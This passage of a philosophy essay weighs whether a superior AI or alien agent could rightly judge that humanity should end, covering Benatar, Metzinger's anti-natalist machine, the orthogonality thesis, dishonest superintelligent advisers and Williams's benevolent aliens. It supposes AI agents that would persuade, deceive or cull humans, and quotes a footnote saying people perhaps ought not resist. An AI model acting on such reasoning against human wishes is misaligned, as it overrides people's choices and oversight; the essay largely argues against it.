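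He supports the asymmetry with judgments many people share. Most people think it wrong to have a child who will live in agony, but few think a couple has a duty to have a child because the child would be happy. People feel sad about those who suffer on a distant island, but they don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

The main objection to David Benatar's argument is that he has no good reason to treat the absence of pain differently from the absence of pleasure. If the absence of pain can be good for someone who never exists, the absence of pleasure should be bad for them. If the absence of pleasure is neutral because nobody misses it, the absence of pain should also be neutral because nobody feels relieved. Either way, existing is better than never existing for a person whose life contains much more pleasure than pain.

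Benatar's examples may also have other explanations. Perhaps couples have no duty to have happy children because morality rarely requires people to take on a burden as great as raising a child. Benatar replies that there would be no such duty even if having children were no burden. Most people probably agree, but they also think that a pinprick can't make a blissful life worse than no life at all. Benatar can't rely on common judgments for his premises and then dismiss them when they count against his conclusion.

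Even if Benatar is right, his argument gives a superior agent little support for culling or sterilising humans. He thinks that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing, and that death usually harms the person who dies. He therefore distinguishes a "dying extinction", in which people stop having children, from a "killing extinction", which he rejects. He also worries that the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to grow food or nurse them, and he considers letting some people have children so that the population shrinks gradually. He defends a legal right to have children, at least for now. An agent that agreed with all this could try to persuade people to stop having children, but it would have no grounds for a cull.

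### Which human values would the agent be following?

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor is sympathetic to much of what Metzinger's machine believes. He sees many reasons to think that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and finds merit in the idea of existence bias. But he doesn't think the machine could simply work out what human values imply, because its makers would first have to decide what counts as an answer.

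Suppose a machine's makers tell it to infer people's values from their choices. It will never find that people are biased, because it will assume that they value whatever they choose. Since most people choose to go on living, it will want them to. Suppose the makers instead ask it what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. The machine then has to decide which parts of a conflicted mind to trust. A mother may say that her children are the best thing in her life, although most of the hours she spends with them are tiring or dull. The machine could believe her or add up the hours, and Gloor thinks many such choices have no uniquely correct answer. If it adds up the hours and becomes an anti-natalist, that is partly a result of its makers' instructions.

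Gloor also objects that Metzinger considers only how people feel, not their goals or what gives their lives meaning. A woman who spends ten years on a difficult novel may have more bad days than good ones and still be right that her life is going well. Metzinger's machine does count frustrated wishes as well as pain, but it only tries to minimise them, so it would count every failed draft as a harm without counting the finished book as a benefit.

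If the machine insists on its conclusion, Gloor suggests that people might accept it provided the machine could persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. Otherwise they would have to choose between trusting the way they had built it and trusting their own sense of which outcomes are unacceptable. He doesn't say which they should choose. People have had moral blind spots before, so they would learn little from a machine that could never contradict them. But if there are no moral facts to discover, a machine whose conclusions end up far from anything people care about hasn't obviously made moral progress.

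Metzinger himself describes a better outcome, Scenario 2. If human brains produce too much suffering, the machine might help people change them through meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology until their lives were clearly worth living. Gloor likes this idea because far more people could support it than could support universal anti-natalism. He wants a future with broad support, comparatively little suffering, and safeguards in case the plan goes wrong. He would accept some suffering, since some people may want to go rock climbing and be frightened now and then.

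Scenario 2 is a serious problem for an agent that wants to end humanity out of pity. Doctors try to treat a patient's pain, and consider ending the patient's life only when nothing else works and the patient asks them to. An agent far more intelligent than any doctor would have to explain why it couldn't offer people better lives. It shouldn't change people's brains without their permission, but it could offer them the choice.

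### Does intelligence bring moral insight?

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine is both wise and kind. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, denied that intelligence guarantees kindness. His "orthogonality thesis", which Dung defends in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into them, including people. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* quotes him as saying that by intelligence he means "something like instrumental rationality", which is skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end, whatever the end is.

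Many people doubt the thesis because intelligent people seem to learn moral lessons along with everything else. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis, and Hitler was persecuting many of the scientists who opposed him. The philosopher Peter Railton has a better argument. He suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that a machine that becomes very good at one will tend to become good at the other, though he doesn't claim that it must.

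Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about morality. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It would have no reason to give up that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

The mathematician Olle Häggström set out an answer open to moral realists, who think that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If people can know such facts, a superintelligence would know them. Some philosophers also think that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must feel some motivation to do it. If so, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards this link between moral judgement and motivation.

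Dung thinks this answer misunderstands the link. Philosophers who believe in the link accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They deny only that her moral judgments would be sincere. In the same way, a machine that declared killing wrong while turning people into paperclips would not be making a sincere judgment, but its insincerity would not make it any less dangerous.

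Humans who heard a verdict against them would therefore have to ask whether the agent was being honest. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that humanity ought to die out, and that nine in ten superintelligent advisers are honest and always right, while the tenth has its own goals and recommends extinction half the time, whatever the truth. Out of 10,000 advisers, 590 would recommend extinction, of whom 90 would be honest and 500 would not. The recommendation would be right in 95 of those cases, because 5 of the dishonest advisers would be right by chance. Hearing it should therefore raise the humans' estimate from 1% to only 16%. If they had started at 30%, it should raise their estimate to 89%.

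The figures are invented, but they show that a mostly reliable adviser shouldn't convince people who already had good reason to think its advice was very unlikely to be right. People could also examine its arguments, but a being that good at arguing might be able to make a bad argument look sound.

Dung adds in a footnote that if human extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist an agent that brought it about.

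### Would it matter if nobody were left?

Whether extinction could be good depends partly on what is bad about it. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes three positions. On *equivalence* views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On *further-loss* views, it is also bad because of what it prevents, such as future lives, discoveries and works of art. *Pro-extinctionists* think a world without people would be better than one with them, usually because of how much people suffer or harm other species.

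These positions differ most about an agent that persuades everyone to stop having children.

| | Everyone freely stops having children | The agent kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Not bad, unless the last people suffer | Terrible |
| Further-loss views | Very bad | Terrible, and worse than the deaths alone |
| Pro-extinctionism | Good | Terrible for those killed, though the world would be better afterwards |

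Almost nobody in this debate defends killing, even among those who would like humanity to end. Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, an extreme environmental group that wanted to exterminate people with engineered diseases. Secretly sterilising everyone would fall between the two columns. An equivalence theorist would count the grief of people who had wanted children, and the despair of those who knew they were the last generation.

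Further-loss views can make extinction seem almost infinitely bad. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that if humanity lasted another ten million years at a stable size, about 500 trillion people might still be born. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it would be the greatest crime imaginable if everyone refused to have children.

But a further-loss view may not protect *humans*. If what matters is that the future contains a lot of knowledge and happiness, an agent might let humanity die out and fill the planet with beings that produce more of both. Anyone who objects has to value humans for something other than the good things they produce.

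### Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), argued that people are entitled to care about humans because they are human. He began by denying that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. Humans are, however, important to one another. People try to rescue human beings from a burning building without first asking how intelligent they are.

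Williams then imagined kind, reasonable aliens arriving with long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they offer to rid humans of it painlessly. Some humans would want to collaborate and others to resist, and Williams expected utilitarians to be among the collaborators.

He then made the case harder by supposing that the aliens study human history and conclude that human prejudices can't be reformed, so things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams didn't see how someone who believes in a universal morality could be sure that their reluctance to agree was anything more than another selfish prejudice. He didn't say that wise aliens would think this, or that every such person would have to agree with them. He wrote that the only question left is "Which side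 are you on?"

Williams compared the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending its identity against a larger group that wants to absorb it. Basques who want to keep their language don't have to prove that it is better than Spanish. He thought people already have a similar loyalty to their species, but rarely need to put it into words because no other creature on Earth can argue with them. He knew that group loyalty often goes with lies and violence. He also accepted that people who condemn speciesism are often right about particular ways humans treat animals.

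Williams had a further reason to distrust an impartial judge. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally, like the sympathetic spectator whom Rawls criticised. Williams thought that even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by it would destroy the planet if they could. He concluded that people's inability to care equally about all suffering isn't a failing, because caring that way would drive them mad.

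Metzinger's machine closely resembles this observer and reaches nearly the conclusion Williams expected. Williams took that conclusion as proof that something had gone wrong, but Metzinger asks whether the machine might have discovered something true.

### "I'm on the side that does what is right"

Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) quotes Singer's 2009 reply to Williams at length. Singer said he had never proposed an observer who cared only about suffering. His observer would also consider happiness, and only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want the planet destroyed. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humans. But if there were none, he said, people should put aside their tribal instincts and answer Williams, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

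The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks that being a person matters, where a person is roughly a self-aware being that can reason. He attacked the idea that being human matters in itself. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu test this by changing who is in Williams's burning building. If the humans inside are permanently unconscious, the case for sending every available rescuer is much weaker. If a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien who is a person, they think the rescuer must save the alien.

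Pugh and colleagues are less sure about a choice between saving an alien person and saving a human person. Saving the human might be permissible, because humans share a history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. But they think this shared history gives only a weak reason to favour the human, which applies once people have met their stricter duties to all persons.

On this view, loyalty to humans is little more than a tie-breaker, so it couldn't justify resisting the aliens if a great deal were at stake for others. But if humans are persons, they don't need loyalty to protect them from being killed, since the aliens have stringent duties to persons too. Savulescu himself gives humans less protection than this suggests, because he thinks moral status can keep rising with mental ability. Grau quotes him as saying that we might have reason to save or create "vastly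 superior lives" rather than continue the human line.

Pugh and colleagues discuss another reason for keeping humans, which comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen thought it right to have some bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Suppose builders could put up a more beautiful pyramid at Giza, but only by demolishing the Great Pyramid. Many people would refuse and would not think themselves irrational for it. Cohen thought humans, including some of their faults, were worth preserving in a similar way. He accepted that a big enough improvement could outweigh this reason.

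### What does "human" mean?

Savulescu calls species an arbitrary category, since it depends on something like which creatures can interbreed. Grau answers that Williams didn't mean the biologist's category. Savulescu asks us to imagine discovering that half the people alive are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects that nobody would mind much, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks people wouldn't mind because they would still regard their silicon neighbours as human. By "human" most people mean something like "one of us", and people used the word long before anyone knew about genes. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and argues that Williams is describing a morally relevant fact about people.

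Cora Diamond, an American philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, had made a related point in 1978 about why people don't eat their dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be perfectly good. A corpse can't reason or suffer, so a theory based only on mental abilities has trouble explaining this. Diamond argued that regarding someone as a human being already includes the idea that they are not food. In a later essay, she defended Williams and argued that Singer and others had misunderstood him.

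These examples show that most people treat "human" as a moral idea, but not that the idea is a good one. As Grau reports, McMahan asks whether funeral customs count against theories like Savulescu's or whether the theories count against the customs. Many people once had an equally deep sense that their own nation or race was "us". An alien also wouldn't be bound by what a word means to humans, and it might have its own word for "one of us" that left humans out.

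Grau also defends Williams's claim about the nightmare. He thinks that adding the world's pleasures would hardly console an observer who really felt all its agony. He compares this to a question in Dostoevsky's novel, where Ivan Karamazov asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world in which everyone was finally happy if he had to torture one child to death to do it. Alyosha says no, and Grau thinks most people would agree.

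Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one. The difference matters because destroying this world would kill billions of people, most of whom want to live. The argument also depends on the observer having a mind like a human's. A superior agent might understand everyone's pain without going mad, just as a good surgeon can work calmly on a badly injured patient. If so, Williams's nightmare is no reason to distrust its judgment.

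Savulescu allows humans to fight back against the aliens, but because he thinks self-interest can be a good reason to act against morality. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether someone with an impartial morality could justify resisting on *moral* grounds. Grau finds Singer's answer more candid. He suspects that the two sides have different sensibilities that no argument will fully reconcile.

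### May people resist a verdict that is right?

Even if Williams is right that loyalty to humanity is a good reason to resist, that doesn't show that the aliens are wrong. Many people would forgive a mother for hiding her guilty son from the police and still think that the police should arrest him. Thomas Hobbes held that even a justly condemned prisoner may fight the executioner. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger attacking him would be in the right, and that he would be too if he struck it down.

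Loyalty therefore gives humans a reason that the aliens don't share. An alien equally loyal to its own species could use the same reasoning to side with the aliens. A third species watching the dispute would have to decide on other grounds.

Williams might have rejected the question of who is really right, since he thought there was no cosmic viewpoint from which to ask it. This defence would reduce the aliens' verdict to their opinion, but it would also stop humans from calling the verdict mistaken from a cosmic viewpoint. If invaders came to kill their children, most people would want to go further and say that the children had done nothing to deserve it, which is a reason the invaders ought to recognise whatever their species. Aliens could recognise Cohen's reason too, because they can see the value of something that already exists, just as a tourist can see the value of the Great Pyramid.

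Loyalty also can't excuse everything. If a country is committing genocide, a loyal citizen shouldn't help to keep out an army that has come to stop it. But the citizen may certainly resist if the army plans to kill the whole population, including the babies. The aliens in Williams's harder case are like an army with that plan. They might be right that humans are prejudiced and cause great harm, and humans might owe it to others to change. Even if humans couldn't change, the aliens could try to contain them. Williams mentions a non-aggression pact, under which two species that couldn't live together would keep their distance.

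Metzinger's machine is harder to resist in this way because, if asked which side it was on, it could honestly say humanity's. It wants no more people to be born because it pities them, and it thinks this follows from what humans themselves value. Someone could be loyal to humans and agree with it. Some couples who risk passing on a terrible disease already decide not to have a child, out of concern for the child.

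But those couples make the decision themselves. Other people could hear the machine's argument, conclude that it gives too much weight to suffering, and have a child. If nearly everyone did so after hearing the best case a superintelligence could make, that would be some evidence that the machine had misunderstood what they valued. Metzinger expects that people would instead declare war on the machine at once, and he would attribute their refusal to existence bias.
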